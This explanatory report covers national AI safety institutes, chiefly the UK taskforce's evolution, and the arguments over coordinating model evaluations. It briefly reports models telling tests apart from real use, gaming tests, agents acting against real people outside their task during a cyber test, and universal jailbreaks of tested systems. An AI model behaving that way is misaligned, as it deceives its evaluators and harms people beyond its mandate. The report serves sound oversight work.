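# National AI safety taskforces and international coordination on AI risk

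## What is a national AI safety taskforce, and why would countries coordinate?

A national AI safety taskforce is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advises ministers on the risks they pose. The United Kingdom set up the first one in 2023 and made it a permanent institute within the year. Several other governments followed, and "safety institute" became the common name for these bodies, whatever their official titles. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* gives the usual definition: a specialised, state-backed body that evaluates AI systems, researches safety, and shares information among the people who need it.

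National AI safety taskforces are small by government standards. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has, by its own count, over 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart had about a dozen staff and $10 million when Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

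### How a safety institute differs from its neighbours

Unlike a regulator, a safety institute usually cannot order a company to do something or punish it for refusing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the new body was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The position had not changed by October 2026, when the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

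Araujo and colleagues think this weakness has been useful because, without powers to fine or forbid, the early institutes stayed small and expert and kept out of political fights. The institutes also had some leverage, because a company that turned down a government request might face a stricter one later. But Araujo and colleagues concede that rules might be technically sounder if the people who write them worked alongside the people who run the tests. The European Union has moved partway towards this. Its AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act, making it the main exception among bodies that otherwise only test and advise.

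Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, turn existing practice into agreed written norms. They consult widely and so move slowly. Institutes can supply them with tested methods, and *Towards technical best practice* describes the UK institute's work as practice that could later inform formal standards. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the institute began inside the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

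An advisory council gives opinions on evidence that other people have gathered. For example, a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback on drafts of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the research on AI risk. A safety institute also advises, but it can run its own experiments.

### Frontier models, evaluations and testing before release

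An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The Bletchley Declaration, agreed by the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold moves as new models are released. The Declaration also covers narrow systems, built for one task, that could cause harm, and the UK government gave its AI Safety Institute the same scope.

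An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers start with a question, for example whether a model could help an untrained person break into a computer network. They choose or write relevant tasks, give the model suitable tools, and vary the instructions and settings until they are fairly confident they have seen the best it can do. Testers call this last step elicitation. Then they score the output and keep logs so others can check the work. The first joint guidance from the Network, a group of ten safety institutes and similar bodies, covers these steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

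Evaluations can most easily mislead at the elicitation stage, because a test that doesn't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities makes a capable model look harmless. The UK government's founding paper already listed this "evaluation-capability gap" as a research problem. The paper also defined evaluations as measurements without pass or fail marks, so someone else decides how to act on the results.

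Companies already test their own models, but the UK government argued in 2023 that governments should test them too, because company tests followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. State testers are also free of the commercial pressure to launch. Some tests also require secret knowledge, because a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work without knowing how the weapon works. The government argued that only states could run these evaluations.

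Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, gives the developer a chance to fix problems before release. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the UK institute found "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system it tested. The institute works with developers to fix these weaknesses. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* quotes the institute's two purposes for its work with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which were to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help developers strengthen their security.

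None of this proves that a model is safe. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report this and also found that such testing had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after release.

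### The case for coordination

Countries have a reason to coordinate because companies in only a few of them, chiefly the United States and China, build the frontier models that people use nearly everywhere. Bengio and colleagues put adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most governments therefore have no frontier developer at home to question. Araujo and colleagues doubted in 2024 that even the EU and Canadian bodies, given their money, staff and access to companies, could do leading evaluation work without partnering with the British and Americans. To know what their citizens are using, these countries need information from someone with access. The UK government accepted this in 2023 and promised to share evaluation results with countries where the models would be used, where it could do so securely.

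Harms cross borders too. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computers in a third, and the Bletchley Declaration called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". The benefits of testing also cross borders. When a developer fixes a flaw that British testers found, users of that model in Kenya or Japan benefit without their governments doing anything. Each government therefore has some reason to let another pay for the testing, and if they all reason that way, too little testing happens. Coordination is one way for governments to share the cost.

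AI safety institutes spend most of their money on staff. Few experts can test a frontier model well, and fewer want a government job. Commentators on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act described how the UK institute competed for them with its own head-hunters, trips to California, unusually high pay and fast hiring. They warned that the EU would lose candidates to London if it recruited in the ordinary way. If ten institutes each try to build a complete team, they are partly bidding against one another.

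The institutes may also be duplicating each other's work. Araujo and colleagues observed that the early institutes mainly ran general evaluations that were not specific to their own countries, and expected each additional institute to contribute less. They suggested that institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply, could study the governance of computing power, while countries with many AI researchers could do more of the research. Having many institutes also burdens developers, because each one that wants early access asks for staff time and a secure connection in the weeks before a launch. A company that receives ten such requests has a reason to refuse them all.

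Finally, one country's rules can fail because another country has none. A developer can release a model first where the rules are least demanding, and users can turn to a foreign model. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A national restriction on a closed model may delay access to similar abilities by no more than that. Safety institutes can do less about this problem than about the other reasons for coordination, because they don't make rules. They can give comparable evidence to the governments that do, but that evidence helps only if the countries where open models originate take part, and China, where both of these models were developed, is outside the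 Network.

### The case against close coordination

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that properly estimating the damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few states would share with a rival. Tests for chemical and biological dangers raise the same difficulty. Even among allies, sharing a test widely can spoil it, because leaked questions may end up in the next model's training data. The Canadian institute has therefore argued for openness about aims and methods, with "selective disclosure" of the dangerous details.

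Commercial and strategic advantage is hard to separate from safety. The clearest example is elicitation, the techniques used to draw out a model's capabilities. Telling language models to "think step by step" markedly improved their performance on many tasks, which was as useful to developers as to testers. A state that shares its best elicitation techniques may therefore be giving others a way to make models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues also raise the possibility of sabotage, such as a hidden back door in jointly built software. Araujo and colleagues note that a developer may trust one government with an unreleased model but object to the details passing through several. Concerns about advantage can also interrupt work between allies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked US developers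 to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days.

These objections are valid, but they do not apply to every kind of cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues apply a similar test to AI and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on common protocols and verification methods than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Within evaluation, a test for biased or false content reveals much less than a test of hacking ability.

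Governments also disagree about what counts as a risk. The UK government's 2023 definition of AI safety covered social and economic harm as well as physical harm. France put more weight on innovation. A Chinese technical standard for testing AI output lists ethnic discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, which most governments would recognise as risks, but it also lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which most would not. Governments that disagree about risk can still agree on measurements more easily than on judgements. If a model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, two institutes could agree on that figure and still advise their ministers differently.

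The least discussed objection to coordination is that testers who work closely together may all miss the same problem. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it, or in a popular set of tasks, could produce the same wrong result in several countries, and officials would take the agreement as confirmation. Similarly, a model that recognises a standard test environment could behave well for every institute that uses it.

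The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's cyber tests, AI agents (models that act through software tools) took sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. It also reports that other organisations had seen unintended actions in their own evaluations. The circumstances differed, so the incidents do not establish a common fault, but they show that several testers can be surprised by similar behaviour at about the same time.

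The case for pooling scarce expertise therefore conflicts with the case for independent checks. How much weight each deserves depends on what a second test adds. Repeating the same procedure on the same model catches little besides slips, which makes the burden on the developer hard to justify. A test that a different team designed from scratch can reveal something the first team never thought to look for. In a related argument, Araujo and colleagues defend some overlap between institutions as an extra line of defence.

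### Four degrees of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from a phone call to a treaty. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that the Seoul Statement, the 2024 text that founded the Network, set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed things that cooperation "may include", among them sharing information, developing best practice, and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations. Coordination can be divided into four degrees, ordered from the least trust required to the most.

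Institutes can exchange information by telling each other what they have found, and the receiving institute needs no laboratory of its own. A British minister promised to share findings with allies in February 2025, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Confidentiality and the need for the developer's consent limit what institutes can share.

Sharing methods means giving partners the software, task designs and scoring guidance used in testing. General tools such as Inspect reveal little sensitive information, but elicitation techniques can reveal a lot. An institute that receives a method can produce its own findings, so it depends less on what a partner chooses to disclose.

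In joint testing, institutes run the same or matched evaluations and compare the results, as the UK and US institutes did with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Differences between the results show how much a score depends on the tester. Joint testing may also require each side to give the other access to its systems, and sometimes to an unreleased model.

When institutes accept each other's results, one relies on a partner's evaluation instead of repeating it. This saves developers and testers the most time, but it also carries the greatest risk that every institute misses the same problem, because nobody repeats the evaluation. Araujo and colleagues saw a step in this direction in Japan, whose institute planned to use evaluations from partners abroad and do no research and development itself.

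### The main bodies and their names

The institutes' names have changed often enough to cause confusion. The UK and US institutes both dropped "safety" from their titles in 2025. *AI Safety Institutes*, an online reference note, links the British change to a sharper focus on cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material, and chemical and biological misuse. Founding dates also depend on what is counted. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates Singapore's body to June 2022, but Singapore did not designate that centre as its safety institute until May 2024. Canada announced its institute seven months before founding it, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The same article says India, which is not a member of the Network, announced its own on 30 January 2025, one day before France created INESIA. Australia, Kenya and South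 Korea complete the Network's membership.

| Body | Names and dates |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023); Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
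| Japan | AI Safety Institute (February 2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre (June 2022), designated as the AI Safety Institute (May 2024) |
| European Union | AI Office (May 2024) |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (November 2024) |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced January 2025) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA (January 2025) |
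| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024); International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

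## How was the UK Foundation Model Taskforce set up?

The British government announced the UK Taskforce on 24 April 2023 with £100 million of start-up money. Its job was to help the UK build and adopt foundation models, and had little to do with testing them. A foundation model is an AI model trained on so much text, imagery or other data that people can use it for many different tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Under the plan in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the Taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure for these models and on public service procurement, with the first public service pilots starting within six months. Ministers hoped for faster diagnoses in hospitals and more teaching time in schools. They also wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning national expertise and equipment that public services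 could draw on.

The plan included safety mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) similarly described the taskforce as a body for boosting the country's "sovereignty and competitiveness".

### From adoption to safety

By June, the taskforce's priorities had shifted towards safety. On the 18th, ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. That spring, he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race towards "God-like" AI. In the UK government's notice of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers made safety research a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth wrote in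 his public call for recruits that he had £100 million "to spend on AI safety", money that had been for infrastructure and procurement eight weeks earlier.

Ministers did not present this as a reversal, and the June notice still promised to seize the opportunities of AI. But between the two announcements, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had decided to host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The Taskforce now needed work to present by then, and research on risk suited a safety summit better than a pilot project in a hospital.

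The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Twelve days later, a minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluation, but still described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt safe AI (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By November, the government was citing that sum as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country.

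### What the Vaccine Taskforce model supplied

Ministers said in April and June that they were copying the Vaccine Taskforce, which obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who reported to the Prime Minister, and it ordered several candidate vaccines before trials had shown which worked.

The new Taskforce followed this model closely. Hogarth was also an investor from outside the civil service. He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the government promised him "agility and delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. The director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. The government also committed money early, setting aside £100 million before the Taskforce had a chair, a research plan or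 a settled purpose.

Hogarth could decide quickly what to work on, but his delegated authority did not exempt him from the normal system for spending public money. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose top official remained answerable for its spending. The Treasury applied its usual controls, and appointments followed the department's ordinary rules on conflicts of interest.

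The biggest difference was that a vaccine programme buys a defined product. Officials can specify the number of doses, a clinical trial shows whether the vaccine works, a separate regulator approves it, and the job is largely done when enough people have been vaccinated. An evaluation team had no comparable product to order. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was dangerous, and the question had to be revisited with each new model. The work therefore had no natural end, which made a temporary taskforce a poor fit.

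The government's bargaining position was also weaker. Vaccine makers wanted its orders, whereas the leading AI developers didn't need its £100 million and could decline to share their models. The Taskforce had to rely on voluntary access, which several developers had promised by the time Hogarth was appointed.

### Hiring researchers into a ministry

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Hogarth tracked progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, and from 2024 he also published headcounts.

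| Date | Combined frontier AI experience | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Hogarth's arrival | 3 years | 1 researcher |
| 7 September 2023, first report | over 50 years | not given |
| 30 October 2023, second report | 150 years | not given |
| 5 February 2024, third report | 168 years | 23 researchers |
| May 2024, fourth report | not given | over 30 researchers |
| 2026, institute's website | not given | over 100 |

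Combined years of experience give some idea of a team's seniority, but one veteran adds as much as several newcomers, and the total doesn't measure what the team has produced. If the 168 years in the third report belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, which was a long time in such a young field. At the same average, the October team would have had about 20 people.

Hogarth began recruitment with an open call for specialists anywhere in the world to fill in an online form, and he repeated the call in his progress reports. He admitted that the Taskforce could not match the industry's pay and said it would "compete on mission" instead. Commentators quoted earlier described the UK institute's pay as unusually high, but a salary can be generous for the civil service and still be far below what a developer would offer.

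The Taskforce also let people join without giving up their other careers. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, temporarily lent its two founders to the government. These arrangements brought in senior people quickly, but some of them soon left. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had agreed with the institute by February to collaborate in other ways.

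Hiring well-known people probably made later recruitment easier. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a candidate who doubted in July 2023 that the Taskforce would attract someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governance, joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who would not move to London.

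Researchers also needed computing power comparable to what they would have had in industry. The Taskforce first worked with the data science team in the Prime Minister's office to get it. For larger experiments, the government relied on the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers, and tripled the investment in them to £300 million in November 2023. The institute was to have priority access, but the new machines came too late to help the Taskforce. The government did not expect them to run before summer 2024, and DSIT dates the launch of the largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, to July 2025.

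### Objections and replies

Hogarth had money in AI companies and was about to receive privileged information about the industry. To address this, the government said in the notes to his appointment that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that other measures would take effect from his first day. The sale removed the most direct conflict of interest. But the government gave it only as an example of what he had agreed to, so outsiders could not tell how the agreement treated other interests, such as his fund's investments.

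The Taskforce's closeness to developers was harder to fix. It hired staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it could test unreleased models only if their makers agreed, which gave it a reason to go easy on them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the permanent institute when it opened.

The Taskforce replied that without a neutral third party, companies would be "marking their own homework". That is a good argument for having a government tester, but it doesn't show that this one was independent enough. The advisory board helped somewhat, because it included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, whose careers did not depend on the industry. But a team with no links to the companies would have struggled to do the tests, because few people outside them had worked on frontier models. It is somewhat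 reassuring that the institute has since reported ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

Other critics feared a narrow focus on extreme risks. Many researchers who studied bias, surveillance and labour argued in 2023 that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms that were already happening. The Taskforce worked on both extreme risks and existing harms. The secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project came to design tests of social effects, and societal harm was one of four subjects that the team demonstrated at the summit. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

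The critics were partly right. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's published examples of research areas no longer included bias or discrimination, which had been among the government's evaluation priorities in 2023. Most of the examples concerned misuse, safeguards and control. But work on social impact continued, led from early 2024 by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, and in 2026 the institute still studied how AI could influence people's views.

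It was also unclear what had happened to the April plan's aim of increasing AI adoption. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told a House of Lords committee that making advanced AI safer would "pave the way for increased adoption" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). This is plausible for cautious users such as hospitals, but safety work doesn't replace the investment that ministers had announced. The first pilots in public services were due by late October, but neither of the Taskforce's two progress reports mentions one. Other officials may have run some.

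### A permanent institute, then a new name

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that an AI Safety Institute would take over the Taskforce's work, and the government launched it at the summit on 2 November. Hogarth remained chair, the researchers became the institute's first staff, and the advisory board continued. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability would stay with DSIT as policy work. The institute kept only the research and evaluations, so a different team was responsible for the Taskforce's original purpose just over six months after the April announcement.

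The government promised to keep funding the Taskforce at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This gave researchers more reason to take a job there than a one-off grant would have, although a later government could change the budget. Donelan also wrote to the committee that the most sensitive tests should stay inside government because they require secret knowledge and because tests that bear on national security "could have legal ramifications for private actors". A company that tests whether a model can help make a weapon may risk breaking the law.

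The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a new criminal misuse team and partnerships with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Hogarth played down the change. The journalist Raywood quoted him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

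The make-up of the 2023 advisory board and the early choice of cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons as subjects for testing support Hogarth's view. But in 2023 the government had defined AI safety to include social and economic harm, and had used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems from attack and theft. The new title fitted the institute's existing work on dangerous misuse, but described research on social effects less well.

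### Resources and place in government in 2026

The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year, and DSIT gave the same figure for 2025–26. That is about two-thirds of the Taskforce's original £100 million. The institute says it can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

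In October 2026 the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). He presented it as a single sum, so it can't be added directly to the annual budget. He also put £60 million more into a fund for British AI companies. DSIT had already set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, backed by up to £500 million. This separate body revived the aim of national capability, which the Taskforce had lost in 2023, with up to five times the Taskforce's original funding.

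The institute is no longer part of DSIT. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and shared out its work. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The institute's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November.

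Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to run overall strategy and promote growth and public-sector use of AI. It is separate from the earlier UK Taskforce, though its job is close to the one ministers gave that body in April 2023.

Outside observers disagreed about whether the move would help. It brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but spread AI policy across several departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought it unclear how much of this the minister for AI would oversee. Ball also quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with the government before September or October, while officials found out who they now worked for.

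The leadership changed in the same months. For personal reasons, Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of September. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The institute kept its direct access to the Prime Minister. De Zoete and Burnikell addressed Burnham themselves in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which his office published on 30 November.

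The institute is still legally a unit of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, began his case for expert institutions with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the inspectorate began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison explains why a government would want its own experts, but the institute's hundred or so specialists, unlike the factory inspectors, have no law to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not say that the institute would gain powers.

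### Which choices made it fast

Eighteen weeks after the Taskforce began work, its staff had 150 years of combined experience and had prepared demonstrations for the summit. By February 2024 its successor was testing models before their release. Most of the evidence for how this happened comes from Hogarth's reports. He compared them to a start-up's updates to its investors, so they dwell on success, but they still support some explanations of the Taskforce's progress better than others.

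The Prime Minister's backing probably mattered most. It secured the developers' promises of access, which a new team in a junior department could hardly have obtained alone, and it brought Ilott from Downing Street to run the civil service side. It also gave recruits reason to think someone would act on their findings. The AI Security Institute still uses this connection to attract staff. Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers "direct lines to No. 10".

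The summit deadline seems to have been a close second in importance. The Taskforce's combined experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit but grew by only 12% in the three months after it, even though the chair was the same and funding was now secure. Hogarth described those three months as a time to consolidate, and the departures of Krueger and Chowdhury would have lowered the total. The easiest people to recruit may also have joined first. But the slowdown would be hard to explain if the Taskforce's structure alone had produced the earlier pace.

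Having an outside chair helped with hiring. Hogarth knew whom to ask and could judge whether they were good, as could Rajkumar, who hired alongside him. The department had one frontier researcher and could not have done this without them. Part-time posts and secondments saved months of waiting for people to leave their jobs. Early funding let Hogarth start making offers in June without first having to win a budget.

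Special spending powers explain much less of the result, since the Taskforce had no exemption from Treasury controls. The Vaccine Taskforce model cannot explain it by itself either, because the same structure and the same £100 million were also supposed to deliver pilots in public services, and the Taskforce reported none. It moved quickly on the part of its job that had a deadline, a small number of experts to recruit and a chair who cared about it.

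Keeping the body inside a department also saved time. Sunak turned the Taskforce into an institute without an Act of Parliament, and it launched just a week after his speech. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in his first week as Prime Minister, again without an Act, and a successor could close it without one too.

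## What bodies have other countries built, and how do they differ?

Britain built its team from scratch, but few other governments did. Japan put a small secretariat inside an existing agency, and Singapore assigned the work to an existing university research centre. Most of these bodies belong to the same Network, but they differ a lot in what they can do when a partner asks for help.

### The first wave

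By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had something like a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues identified the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" with a shared design. Each was part of government, relied on technical specialists, had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and had no power to regulate. The EU, Canadian, French and Singaporean bodies either worked differently or had published too little for the researchers to classify them.

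The study listed research, standards and cooperation as the functions of a first-wave institute, with evaluations central to all three. Developing a new test is research, and the test can become the basis of a standard once several teams agree on how to run it. It also gives two governments a concrete project to work on together.

Araujo and colleagues also collected criticisms of the institutes. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it. Some American critics feared that a focus on safety would hold companies back in the competition with China. Other criticisms were that institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies or grow too close to the companies whose models they needed access to.

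Several of the study's descriptions are now out of date. All seven jurisdictions in the study were rich, but Kenya has since joined the Network and India has announced an institute. The UK institute has left the science department, and both it and the US institute have dropped "safety" from their names. The study predicted that Japan would rely on evaluations from abroad, but the Japanese government now wants its institute to run its own evaluations.

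Araujo and colleagues' main prediction, that France might start a second wave of institutes focused on innovation as well as safety, was half right. Innovation became more prominent, but in the first wave too. For example, Murakami (2026), the Japanese institute's director, says in the presentation *AISIの活動紹介* that the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

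Of the features these institutes have in common, their lack of regulatory powers has changed least. Even South Korea, which wrote its institute into law, gave it the job of analysing risks and cooperating with others, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

### Who would run the test?

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the country's own institute, groups AI safety bodies by where their influence comes from. Britain and the United States rely on their own testing skill, the EU and France on legal rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea on open-source software and their research communities.

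For joint work, grouping these bodies by who would run a test is more useful. France and the EU then fall into separate groups, because the French body coordinates laboratories and the EU AI Office enforces a law.

| Body | Home | Published funding | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.8 million over four years | Testing unit inside government |
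| Japan | Secretariat in a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | Coordinator, now adding testers |
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | Not given | Coordinator |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | Coordinator, mainly through research funding |
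| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Not given | Coordinator |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million over five years from 2022 | Research centre |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Not given | Research centre |
| European Union | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Office with enforcement duties |

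Kenya is missing from the table because it seems to have no separate institute. Murakami gives founding dates for six other bodies but lists Kenya only as a Network member. The Network has allowed members without a separate institute from the start. For its first meeting, the US government invited each member to send experts from its institute or an "equivalent government-backed scientific office".

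### Australia's testing unit

The UK institute is the model for a testing unit inside government, and Australia's is the newest attempt to copy it. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, after a year in the Network. Ministerial papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describe the announcement as reaffirming the country's commitments under the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit texts, so those commitments were at least part of the reason for it.

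According to its *About us* page, Australia's AI Safety Institute is responsible for testing new models and applications, supporting regulators, and shaping international governance in Australia's interests. By its own description, the institute leaves enforcing the law to the regulators, although Information Age, a technology magazine, reported when the institute was announced that it would also make sure AI companies complied with Australian law.

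The funding is modest. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* shows A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the first four years' funding would pay for about 30 of them.

A team like this can run a partner's test on the same model and check whether it gets the same result. Because its staff are officials, a partner government can clear them to see secret material, and they can brief their own ministers directly. But 30 people cannot cover hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control in any depth, so Australia would probably have to choose among them.

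### Japan and the other coordinators

Japan's institute opened in February 2024, two months after then Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered its creation. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technology organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee under the director, Akiko Murakami, oversees projects. Murakami is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. In spring 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of whom also held another post.

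Japan's institute was always a poor fit with the rest of the first wave. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes fairness, privacy and transparency in its definition of AI safety, and most of the institute's publications are guides for ordinary businesses on evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and appointing a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined a working group with teams on healthcare and robotics. In September 2025 the institute released free software for testing AI systems.

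According to the April 2026 plan, the safety institute had done little of the technical work itself. Japan's Cabinet Office found that it lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or run evaluations. The National Institute of Informatics, one of the five partners, had built datasets for checking Japanese-language output, which the safety institute then gave to other countries under its own name. The safety institute also published testing software as its own that NEC and other contractors had written. Nobody there was checking models for hidden back doors or attempts to steer users' opinions. In January, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a research plan from the economy ministry (METI), had already called the safety institute's staff and budget too weak.

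More money would not solve all the problems of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information and work in different computing environments. It also has several layers of governance and finds it hard to respond quickly.

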